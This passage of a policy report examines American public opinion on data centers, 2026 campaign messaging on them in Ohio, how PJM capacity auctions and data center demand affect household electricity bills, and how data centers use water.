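The center-left think tank Third Way got a much less encouraging result when it asked about building data centers "the right way", meaning that they would use no water and pass no electricity costs to ratepayers. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports that people still split 43% to 41% on having them in their state. That is better than most results for an ordinary data center but still short of majority support, and few developers could promise to use no water.

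Conditions can also reduce support for a project. Plautz and Marshall report that a $10 increase in monthly energy bills halved support for a local data center. At $25, 48% of people who had been open to a data center said they would oppose it. These increases were hypothetical and rose step by step, which draws attention to the price. Still, the responses suggest that much of the support in January was weak.

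### Academic experiments

University researchers have less reason than campaigners to want a particular answer, but their experiments are few and some are small. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes the University of Virginia experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to judge a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home. Participants liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill.

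Respondents expected a data center to benefit the country almost as much as a nuclear plant would, but they expected less for their own town from it than from any of the other three projects. Expected local benefit was closely tied to acceptance. About a third of those judging a warehouse brought up jobs without prompting, always favorably. Only 15% of those judging a data center mentioned them, and a fifth of those comments were skeptical. Respondents also rated data center developers the most willing of the four kinds of builder to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead.

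Random assignment makes the comparison between facilities fair, but it does not show which feature of a data center people dislike, because a warehouse differs from a data center in jobs, power use, ownership and much else. With about 200 people per group, differences of less than roughly 10 percentage points could also be due to chance. However, Gallup and Echelon Insights found the same order for nuclear plants and data centers in larger samples.

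A conjoint experiment measures how much each feature of a project changes support by showing respondents hypothetical projects whose details vary at random, such as the operator, the power source and the effect on electricity prices. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* used this method in Germany. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the operator's origin had a large effect even compared with substantial price increases and different energy sources. Prompting people to think about digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own data and computing, raised support only marginally.

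The preference for European firms has no obvious counterpart in Ohio, where the big developers are American. But the weak effect of the sovereignty prompt is relevant to the argument that the United States must build data centers to stay ahead of China. Both the prompt and the argument use a national goal to justify a local project, and the Virginia respondents already believed that the benefits would go to the country instead of their town.

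Paying residents is another possible remedy, but an expensive one. The National Security Institute calculated that paying every resident of a median-sized county $10,000, the median price respondents named in its June survey, would cost $240 million. Respondents had good reason to name a high price, however, because the company was hypothetical.

Guarantees about electricity bills might also do less to win support than the rankings of worries suggest. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which people who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who expected higher prices. The link shrank by about half once the analysis accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly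 three times as much as any other factor. This was not an experiment, though, and people who dislike a project tend to expect life near it to be worse, so the influence could run the other way.

### Can better explanation repair opinion?

The NRSC wanted companies to win people over by making the case for data centers. The most favorable evidence for this approach comes from the Rainey Center, a policy group sympathetic to the industry, which surveyed 1,010 registered voters in May. It told them that many data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to 10 years. 37% said this made them more supportive, and 6% said it made them less supportive. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) concludes that opposition rests on misinformation that "crumbles when voters get the facts".

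That conclusion is much too strong. The 31-point difference counts people who said their view had changed, including any who already supported data centers, and there was no comparison group. Respondents also heard the industry's case without a reply. The same survey included a before-and-after measure of views on AI, though not on data centers, and it showed no drop in concern. At first, 57% were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities. After a series of questions about AI and jobs, which included several reassuring arguments, 59% were.

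The industry's case does worse when opponents answer it, as they do in real campaigns. In December 2025, Global Strategy Group asked 800 likely Virginia voters to choose between two statements. One credited data centers with about 74,000 jobs and $9 billion a year for the state's economy. The other said that most of the jobs disappear after construction, while higher costs and pollution remain. Voters chose the critics' statement by 68% to 30%, according to CCAN Action Fund's *New Polling on Virginians Views of Data Centers and Rising Energy Costs*. The fund is a climate group, and its pollster wrote both statements, so the margin may overstate support for the critics' view.

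Companies also face distrust as messengers. In Global Strategy Group's April survey, people who distrusted AI companies to look out for them on data centers outnumbered those who trusted them by 27 points. More people trusted local elected officials than distrusted them, by 11 points. Third Way showed 100 swing voters testimony by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and most found it unpersuasive. The group was not a representative sample, but Sagatelova and Becker record an objection, "he's selling his own medicine", that many advertisements would also meet.

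Explanation might still sway people who have no settled view. In POLITICO's January poll, 36% neither supported nor opposed a data center within three miles of home. But in Annenberg's surveys, local opposition rose 12 points between spring and summer, so the early tests probably overstate how many people were still open to persuasion when the NRSC wrote its memo in August. The published evidence gives companies more reason to change what they offer a community than to improve how they describe that offer.

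### Advice to the two parties

Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster, gave Republican candidates much the same advice on 14 September. In a two-page memo obtained by Axios, he wrote that "unqualified support for building more AI data centers is a losing position" (Isenstadt, 2026, *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*). He advised candidates to first agree that worries about bills, the grid and water are valid, and then promise to oppose any project that makes families subsidize it or harms the surrounding community. Only then should they say that a project may go ahead if the company supplies its own power and protects ratepayers and local water.

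Fabrizio told candidates not to say "I support building more data centers", because opponents would use the line in attack advertisements. He also warned them against leading with jobs or China. The Rainey Center's results support him on China. When its respondents ranked seven priorities for data center policy, 10% put beating China first and 36% put it last.

In Fabrizio's own polling, 61% of registered voters favored construction with conditions and 28% favored prohibiting data centers. The 28% figure depends heavily on the question offering a complete ban as the alternative to conditions. Tanden and Higgins (2026) report in *How Americans Want to Make Electricity Less Expensive* that 58% supported a pause on new AI data centers until their effects could be addressed. Their organization, the liberal Center for American Progress, commissioned that survey from Blue Rose.

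Fabrizio wanted the conditions to be enforceable, not voluntary. In the Rainey Center's poll, 61% wanted Congress to make the companies' voluntary pledge on power costs binding, and 15% thought the pledge was enough. That is better evidence for his position than the Blue Rose survey, in which 70% supported requiring AI companies to pay the full cost of their power and 56% supported a voluntary version. Blue Rose presented the requirement as a Democratic policy and the voluntary version as a Republican one, so party labels may explain much of the difference. The requirement had the support of 42% of Trump voters and 97% of Harris voters, compared with 93% and 17% for the voluntary version.

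Climate Power had sent its own advice to Democratic campaign committees and likely 2028 presidential candidates in August. According to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*, the advice was mainly to say that Trump and Republicans had given data centers "a blank check" to raise bills, pollute air and drain water. The group urged Democrats to unite in demanding that companies pay their own way, use clean energy and give communities a real say. It left open whether to seek a temporary moratorium.

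The two parties received nearly the same advice on costs. Fabrizio wanted Republicans to sound like regulators, while Climate Power wanted voters to remember that "Trump owns the party's position". POLITICO's January poll gives some support for Climate Power's strategy. Trump made that strategy easier to follow on the day Fabrizio sent his memo, when he said "it's all a hoax" and praised data centers.

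However, neither party began with much of an advantage. In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), people chose whom they trusted more to protect communities from data centers. Governors won 66% of their match-ups, Democrats in Congress 48% and Republicans in Congress 43%. The Rainey Center found the parties tied at 38%.

### Did the attack beat ordinary themes?

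The closest published check on the NRSC's claim comes from the Center for American Progress. It uses scores from Blue Rose, which compares each proposal with a large stock of others it has tested. Making AI companies pay for their own power was more popular than 99% of those proposals, and a moratorium was more popular than about three-quarters. Electricity costs were also a strong theme in messages, where two versions of a promise to freeze utility rates outperformed 81% and 82% of the others.

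These scores make the claim plausible but don't confirm it, because a policy can be popular without making an effective attack, and the rate-freeze messages were not about a candidate's record on data centers. Voters in the same research ranked AI data centers fourth among the causes of rising utility costs, behind utilities' profits, the oil and gas industry and an aging grid, so an attack on a utility might have done just as well.

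The NRSC attributed the attack's strength to its novelty. New information often does well in a test because respondents haven't yet reacted to it. That advantage should shrink as more voters hear the attack, and Sherrod Brown had already bought a great deal of advertising by the time the NRSC wrote its memo. Even an accurate test from early summer could therefore have overstated the effect of the next advertisement.

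### What private tests cannot establish

Campaigns have good reason to test messages honestly for their own use, because a bad test wastes advertising money. But the NRSC could choose which results to include in a memo to possible allies, and outsiders cannot tell how many attacks it tested or whether the older ones were equally well written. If it tested twenty messages and reported the winner, luck alone would make that message look somewhat better than it was. The phrase "more effective" is also undefined, and could mean that Husted lost votes, that people thought less of him, or only that they said the attack bothered them.

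Even with full publication, the survey would differ from the election in how people encounter a message. Respondents pay attention to a message because the pollster shows it to them, and they usually answer within minutes. Voters in Ohio saw the attack among many other ads, heard Husted's reply and had weeks to forget both.

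## Whether data centers raise electricity bills

Most Americans believe that data centers raise electricity bills. Data centers probably have raised bills for Ohio households since June 2025, and the most easily traced part of that increase is roughly $10 a month. Over the previous ten years, they seem to have had no effect on average prices nationwide, or even to have lowered them slightly. Both findings can be true because a bill has several parts, and a large new customer can raise some and lower others.

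### What a household pays for

An electricity bill covers energy, capacity, transmission and distribution, plus taxes and surcharges. Energy is the electricity itself. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand is highest. Utilities call these two parts together "supply". Transmission pays for the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and distribution pays for the local wires and transformers. Supply makes up about 30% to 50% of a typical bill, the Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham told McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*

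A new data center tends to raise the price of energy at first. Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and switch on more expensive ones as demand rises, which pushes up the wholesale price. If the new demand lasts, developers may build plants that are cheaper to run than the old ones, and the price can come down. Capacity prices follow a similar pattern, but the extra cost comes from having enough plants to meet demand in the busiest hours of the year.

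Transmission and distribution costs are mostly fixed, because a utility has to maintain its poles and wires however much power flows through them. A new customer who needs little extra equipment takes on part of the existing cost and reduces everyone else's share. A data center that needs a new substation and miles of new line adds to the total, and other customers may pay part of the increase. *Quick Facts* (2026), from the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for residential customers, notes that all consumers have historically shared such costs and cites an estimate that transmission upgrades cost Americans about $4 billion in 2024.

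Politicians sometimes mistake an increase in one part of the electricity bill for an increase in the whole bill. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren said that bills near large data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years. McCullough traced the number to a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices at particular points on the grid. Wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill. If supply is 40% of a bill and its price doubles, the whole bill rises by 40%.

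### PJM's capacity auctions

A capacity market is an auction that pays power plants to be available. PJM, which operates the grid in Ohio and all or part of a dozen other states, normally holds its main auction three years before the capacity is needed. It forecasts the highest demand it will face, adds a safety margin and asks plant owners what they would charge to be on call. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, and generally pays every accepted plant in an area the same price. Companies that sell electricity to households pay for this capacity and pass the cost on.

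*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that the market is meant to give power plants money they might not earn from selling electricity alone, so that old plants stay open and developers build new ones. Between the 2018/19 and 2024/25 delivery years, which run from June to May, the capacity price ranged from $29 to $165 per megawatt per day. It then rose ninefold in a single auction. Prices and totals in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives the cost that PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centers.

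| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total, $ billion | Due to data centers, $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 2.2 | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 16.1 | 7.3 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 16.4 | 6.3 |

The total is the price multiplied by the capacity PJM bought. Customers don't pay quite that much, because some utilities own plants or have private contracts that protect them from the auction price.

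Prices have been nearly flat since 2026/27 because they have been at a cap. The cap resulted from an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. When PJM simulated the newest auction, held in July 2026, without the cap, the price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the total was $29.7 billion. PJM said it could not know what plant owners would have bid without the cap.

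High prices have so far attracted little new supply. In July PJM bought 525 megawatts from new and expanded plants and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. The shortfall leaves a smaller reserve, but it doesn't mean there will be blackouts. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the weak response to slow permitting, scarce equipment and investors' doubts about future demand and future auction rules. PJM says the cap can reduce investment, so it may be part of the problem too.

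### The market monitor's estimates

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, estimates how much data centers add to the cost of a capacity auction by calculating what the auction would have cost without their demand and subtracting that from the actual cost. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers, or 38% of the total, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). For the last four auctions combined, the estimate was $29.4 billion, or 46%.

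The monitor reported that data centers had increased the cost of the 2025/26 auction by $9.3 billion, or 174% of the $5.4 billion that PJM would otherwise have paid. That increase was 63% of the actual total.

The amount attributed to data centers has fallen since then, largely because of the cap. The cap lowers the price in the real auction but may not affect the price in the hypothetical one without data centers, so it narrows the gap between them. The monitor's figures imply a cost of about $10.1 billion for 2028/29 without data centers. Subtracting that from PJM's simulated total of $29.7 billion without the cap would put the effect of data centers at nearly $20 billion. This estimate is rough because it combines two organizations' models, but it suggests how much the cap has reduced that effect.

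Much of this cost is for data centers that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the 2027/28 cost to unbuilt facilities that might open in time, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. PJM (2025) said in announcing that auction's results that its peak demand forecast had risen by about 5,250 megawatts, nearly 5,100 of them from data centers.

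The forecast could easily be wrong. In January 2026 PJM cut its estimate of peak demand in summer 2027 from about 164 gigawatts to about 160, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). That four-gigawatt revision is more than half the shortfall in July's auction. Local opposition also makes forecasting harder, because nobody knows which projects will get permits. In *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), a letter to PJM, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asks PJM to prevent excessive prices in its next auction, citing the growing difficulty of getting local approvals.

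### Objections to the estimates

The monitor's method assumes that the rest of the market would have been the same without data centers, which is unlikely over several years. If owners had expected less demand, some would have closed old plants, offsetting part of the fall in price. The method also attributes the whole increase to data centers, although it took both fast growth in demand and slow growth in supply to cause it. A similar calculation that added several gigawatts of new power plants would also produce a much lower price, and someone could use it to blame permitting delays for the same billions of dollars in costs.

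The research firm SemiAnalysis puts most of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe rebuilding the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and which plants to count. They estimate that errors in it cost the region $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model, and its argument suits the data center industry. But the rules clearly matter. PJM changed how it credits power plants in the same auction where the price jumped, and it says the change partly explains why the accredited supply shrank. Dominion's large Virginia territory joined the auction at the same time. The monitor estimates that the total would still have risen from $2.2 billion to $5.4 billion that year without data centers.

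These objections weaken the precise figures more than the general conclusion. Lahvis and colleagues discuss the supply problems at length but still call data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortage. If PJM's rules are bad, that is partly because they now make a sudden increase in demand so expensive.

The estimates also cover only capacity costs, and Bowring says that data centers have raised energy and transmission costs as well. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives a broader figure. PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion so far in 2026, an increase of about $18 billion. Data centers' 9% share of the total is about $5 billion, so even if all of it were new, they would account for less than a third of the increase.

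### From the auction price to a monthly bill

The auction price is in dollars per megawatt per day, so converting it to dollars per household per month takes a few steps. Suppose a home uses 2.5 kilowatts when demand across PJM peaks, which is plausible for a house with the air conditioning on. For 2028/29, PJM requires 0.9401 kilowatts of accredited capacity for each kilowatt of peak demand. The ratio is below one, despite the safety margin, because PJM has already discounted each plant's capacity for the times it is likely to be unavailable. The home therefore needs 2.35 kilowatts of accredited capacity.

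A price of $325 per megawatt-day is 32.5 cents per kilowatt-day. Multiplying by 2.35 kilowatts gives 76 cents a day, or about $23 a month:

2.5 kW × 0.9401 × $0.325 × 30.4 days ≈ $23

This assumes the household's supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price and passes on that cost with no markup or tax. It also assumes the home pays for its full requirement, although PJM bought about 4% less than it wanted. An apartment that uses 1 kilowatt at the peak would pay about $9, and a big house that uses 5 would pay about $46.

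At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same home would have paid about $2 a month, so the increase is about $21. If the monitor's 38% is applied to the $23 charge, data centers account for about $9 of it each month. Without the cap, the charge in most of the region would be about $40.

Bills from 2025 offer a check on the calculation, because the first of the high prices took effect that June. With the other assumptions unchanged, the home's capacity charge would have risen from $2 to $19 a month, with data centers accounting for about $12 of the $19. The typical Ohio household's bill rose by at least $15 a month that year, according to New York Times reporting cited by PolitiFact. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel found that the supply price rose by 10% to 35% for many consumers in June.

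The auctions already held should not change Ohioans' bills much further. The newest price is close to the previous one, so Utility Dive expects it to make little difference when it takes effect in June 2028.

### The evidence that growth lowers prices

Until recently, average retail electricity prices across the U.S. tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and to rise in states where it shrank, according to *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm The Brattle Group. Taking account of states with many data centers did not appear to change this pattern. Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026) reports that many states with big new sources of demand had small price increases or even decreases between 2019 and 2025.

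The usual explanation is that new customers spread fixed costs. If a utility spends $1 billion a year on its network and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the network costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose data centers add 1 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving them costs the utility an extra $50 million a year, the network cost falls to about 9.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for everyone. If it costs an extra $200 million, the network cost rises to about 10.9 cents. The break-even point is $100 million, because the new customers then cost the same 10 cents per kilowatt-hour as the old ones.

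A correlation between states can't prove this happened. Data center companies look for cheap electricity, so they may have picked states where prices were going to stay low anyway. Expensive power can also drive factories away, which would make shrinking demand a result of high prices.

Researchers at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its funding from utilities, and a coauthor elsewhere tried to get around this problem in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). They needed something that influenced where data centers went but had no other connection with recent electricity prices. They chose the length of highway in each state under the federal government's 1947 interstate plan, which could not have been a response to electricity prices in the 2020s. They used the plan to predict data center growth in each state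 and then tested whether the predicted growth went with higher or lower prices, after adjusting for population and the size of the economy.

They estimate that every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity reduced residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, the average household lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which by their estimate made its rates about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. They also found no sign that businesses were widely shifting costs onto households. Within a given state, households tended to pay slightly less for the same amount of power as commercial and industrial use grew.

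This is a serious attempt to separate cause from coincidence, but the size of the 6% effect is uncertain because the highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data center growth. A test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. The method also works only if highways affected electricity prices solely through data centers. Highways attract warehouses and factories too, and if those helped to spread fixed costs, the study may have attributed some of their effect to data centers.

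A more important limitation for Ohio is that the data end in 2024, before the first expensive PJM capacity price reached customers in June 2025. The study also compares states with one another, while PJM's auction spreads the cost of a data center in Virginia across Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. If demand in one state raises prices in all of them, a comparison between those states will miss much of the increase. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states and found a tiny, statistically insignificant increase, but they describe that test as quite weak.

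Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse the effect in the future, and the Berkeley and Brattle presentation notes that the past "may not be a prelude", giving PJM as the example. Watten told Fortune (2026) that electricity differs from goods such as soybeans because its price depends on recovering costs, many of them fixed. This is true of power lines everywhere, but for power plants it fits best where a utility owns them and regulators set its prices.

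### Why the answer depends on place and period

In states such as Ohio and New Jersey, households buy their electricity supply through competitive markets. When demand raises the capacity price there, existing customers pay the higher price for the capacity they already need, as data centers do for theirs. Data centers can thus raise what Ohio households pay for supply even while lowering what they pay per kilowatt-hour for wires. A utility that owns its plants can charge customers closer to its average cost, which a new plant raises only slightly.

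Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and they use over a fifth of its electricity, yet its residential prices rose at about the national average rate between 2019 and 2024. Legislative analysts there concluded in 2024 that existing rates charged data centers appropriately for the costs they caused, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*. But the analysts expected further growth to increase costs for all customers, because utilities would need new infrastructure and might have to import expensive power. PolitiFact cites a forecast that data centers will raise bills by 8% nationally and 25% in places like Virginia by 2030.

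Data centers may also raise household bills outside PJM. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the effect of building all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges caused the rest. Building gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. The increase grew to 1.87 cents when data centers did not share transmission costs, so their payments offset part of the cost of serving them. Companies will probably not build every project they have announced, so 1.64 cents is a high estimate for 2030.

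Data centers are only one reason bills have gone up. The average American household's electricity costs rose 42% in five years, according to federal data that McCullough cites. Between March 2021 and March 2026, residential prices rose 94% in Washington, DC, and 74% in Maryland, both in PJM. They also rose 73% in Maine and 58% in New York, which are outside PJM, so its auctions cannot be the only cause.

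The Berkeley and Brattle researchers attribute most of the recent national growth in electricity costs to transmission and distribution. Much of that spending goes to an aging grid and to equipment that has become more expensive. Wildfires were the main reason California's average price rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024. Natural gas prices cause many of the year-to-year swings, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine and again in 2025. General inflation also accounts for much of the increase. Watten and colleagues find that electricity rates rose by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, compared with 5.8% a year for core consumer prices.

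Ohio had several of these problems at once. *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike* (Abernethy, 2026) reports that the average residential bill rose by about $66 a month, from about $89 in October 2019 (about $1,070 a year) to $155.65 in June 2026. Experts told Abernethy that data centers, PJM's auctions, wars that raised fuel prices and the way Ohio's retail auctions work had all contributed.

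In the worked example, the rise in the capacity price from $100 per megawatt-day in October 2019 to $329 in June 2026 would add about $16 to the home's monthly charge, roughly a quarter of the $66 increase. The part due to data centers is about $11 a month, based on the monitor's estimate for 2026/27. Most of the increase in Ohio therefore came from something other than capacity, although data centers may also have contributed to the remainder through energy and transmission costs. Ohio utilities have cited data center growth in asking for higher transmission and distribution rates, and a researcher at the liberal think tank Policy Matters Ohio told Abernethy that some approved cases may add $10 a month in the coming years.

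### Who pays for the growth

State regulators can limit what other customers pay through a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very large electricity users. Ohio's utilities commission approved a prominent one for AEP Ohio, which serves much of central Ohio. It requires a large new data center to pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity for up to 12 years. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 still pays for 85. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement behind the tariff. The Consumers' Counsel, which had signed the settlement, says the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs to households.

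The tariff deals with the risk that AEP Ohio will build expensive lines for a data center that never opens or never reaches full size, leaving other customers with the bill. But it does not address the capacity price, which depends on demand across all of PJM.

On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers' need for power and infrastructure. The Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2026) says he attended the event, and he has since promoted a bill with a similar aim.

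Bowring argues that the companies cannot keep this promise in PJM under its current rules. Even if a company pays its whole electricity bill and the full cost of its substation, its demand will still raise the auction price that Ohio households pay. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For any that can't, PJM would buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts, so that only those data centers would pay the high price. This would also protect households from paying for unneeded capacity if the forecast turns out too high.

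PJM proposed a less complete measure, an emergency purchase it calls a "reliability backstop". Its existing rules call for such a purchase after three main auctions in a row fall well short, and by July 2026 two had. PJM had planned to hold the purchase in March but moved it up to September, according to Utility Dive. Its staff suggested buying about 6.8 gigawatts, the size of the July shortfall. By 3 August PJM had submitted the plan to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power markets (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

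The plan would fund new supply but wouldn't guarantee that data centers paid for it. PJM can charge the companies that deliver or sell power, but states decide how those companies divide the cost among their customers. PJM's board told states to start writing rules for this immediately and admitted that, without them, it was unclear who would pay. The Joint Consumer Advocates objected that an earlier version would charge utilities or whole zones whether or not they served data centers. The PJM Legislators Collaborative, a group of state lawmakers, wanted PJM to keep large users out of the main auction until they brought their own new supply. In a shortage, it wanted large users without such supply to lose power before other customers.

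Ohio had not settled the question by summer. On 24 June, Ohio House Democrats (2026) asked Governor DeWine to help create a separate class of electricity rates for large data centers before PJM made its purchase. The legislature had no sessions scheduled until the fall.

The disagreement continued after the midterms. PJM planned to hold its next main auction in December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, PJM's market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked for a delay until PJM removed data centers from the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

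### Did bills rise by thousands of dollars?

Supporters of Sherrod Brown ran an advertisement that accused Husted of "causing electric bills to spike by thousands of dollars", according to MPR News. Brown said in a statement to Signal Ohio that Husted's efforts to bring data centers to the state had forced Ohioans "to pay thousands more in higher electric bills".

As a claim about yearly bills, this is false for the average household. Its whole bill was less than $1,900 a year in June 2026, and the increase since October 2019 was about $800. (Abernethy gives the increase as $702, but the two annual bills in the same article are about $798 apart.)

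The claim is closer to being true if "thousands" means the total over several years. If the average bill had risen steadily from October 2019 to June 2026, a household would have paid about $2,700 more over that time than if its bill had stayed the same. But using that figure means blaming data centers for the whole increase, including the parts caused by war, grid repairs and ordinary inflation, and blaming Husted for all the data centers, even though the capacity price reflects demand from Virginia to Illinois.

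The part that can be traced to data centers using the monitor's estimates is far smaller. For the home in the worked example, it is less than $200 between June 2025, when the first high capacity price took effect, and the end of August 2026. Higher energy and transmission costs would add to this, but they would have to be many times that amount to bring the total into the thousands. A household in a large home with electric heating could have paid thousands more over the whole period, though again for many reasons.

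The progressive group Innovation Ohio published a higher estimate. In *Ohioans are Bankrolling Data Centers and Facing Skyrocketing Electric Bills*, Goodnight (2026) wrote in March that data centers would add about $70 a month to the average Ohio family's charges. That is slightly more than the entire increase in the average bill since 2019, so it can't describe what families were already paying. If the forecast proves right, a household would take more than two years to pay an extra $2,000.

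Brown had also blamed rising bills on House Bill 6, a 2019 state law championed by Husted that bailed out failing power plants and led to a bribery scandal. On 1 July he wrote that Ohioans' rates had gone up by $663 a year since it passed. Abernethy rated that statement half true, because much of the increase came from wholesale prices, demand from data centers and Ohio's reliance on natural gas. The law's coal subsidies added $1.30 to $1.50 a month to household bills until they ended in May 2025.

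## Water, land, noise and air pollution

Water use is among opponents' most common complaints about data centers. Electricity costs can spread across a region, but a data center's water use, noise and exhaust mostly affect people nearby. National totals are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular town has a problem.

### How data centers use water

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of cooling servers. First, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips. The liquid usually recirculates through a closed loop of sealed pipes. The building then releases the heat outdoors. An evaporative cooling tower evaporates water to carry the heat away. A dry cooler blows outside air over pipes, like a car radiator, and uses no water. Some sites run dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation on the hottest days.

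The term "closed-loop" describes only the first stage of cooling. The Rainey Center claims that many data centers reuse their cooling water for years, which can be true of the loop even if the same building evaporates a great deal of water in the second stage. In Indiana, a technology company has secured 8 million gallons of water a day for a closed-loop data center because the site will use evaporation in extreme heat.

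Cooling data centers with less water usually takes more electricity. Technology companies report that water-cooled data centers use 25% to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. Since demand in PJM tends to peak on hot summer afternoons, a company that switches to dry cooling to satisfy its neighbors could add to electricity bills across the region. Developers still feel pressure to switch. Aaron Bilyeu of the developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure said "the court of public opinion has spoken loudly" against using water for cooling, according to Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026).

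Published figures often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a data center takes from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return, mainly because it evaporates. Data centers consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of about 12% for customers of public water systems. The rest returns as wastewater.

A data center also uses water indirectly, through the power plants that supply it. Coal, gas and nuclear plants evaporate water when they cool their steam, while wind and solar farms need very little. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief for the water research group Pacific Institute, cites estimates that indirect consumption is 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption.

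The highest ratio of indirect to direct water use comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons directly and 211 billion through electricity in 2023. ITIF points out in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that the laboratory counted evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. ITIF prefers 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour, which excludes hydropower. At that rate, the 176 terawatt-hours that data centers used in 2023 would account for about 83 billion gallons, roughly five times the direct amount. According to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026), a Harvard study of 472 large data centers attributes about three-quarters of their water use to electricity, or about three times their direct use.

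Whether a town will run short of water depends mostly on a data center's direct use. Indirect use, by the power plants that supply its electricity, matters for rivers and energy planning, but most of that water isn't drinking water, and the plant may be in another watershed.

### The latest national estimate

Han and colleagues estimate that American data centers directly withdrew 25 to 29 billion gallons of water in 2024 and consumed 19 to 23 billion. They took water and energy figures from 12 companies' sustainability reports, calculated the water used per unit of computing energy, and applied those rates to the whole industry. The companies accounted for about 86% of hyperscale computing but only 22% of colocation, in which an operator rents space to other companies. The colocation estimate, about half of the total, is therefore less certain.

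Berkeley Lab's widely used water estimate is for 2023. Its newer report, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues' *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), is about electricity. Direct water use has grown since 2014, for which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate of 5.6 billion gallons.

Data centers withdrew about 74 million gallons of water per day in 2024, going by the middle of Han and colleagues' range. That is 0.2% of what the country's public water systems withdraw. Data centers account for a higher share of those systems' consumption, about 1.4%, because so much of the water they withdraw evaporates. If water efficiency stays at its 2024 level, they are projected to account for 0.6% to 1.1% of withdrawals and 4% to 7% of consumption in 2030. Efficiency gains of 10% a year would cut those shares roughly in half.

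### One large site and its water supply

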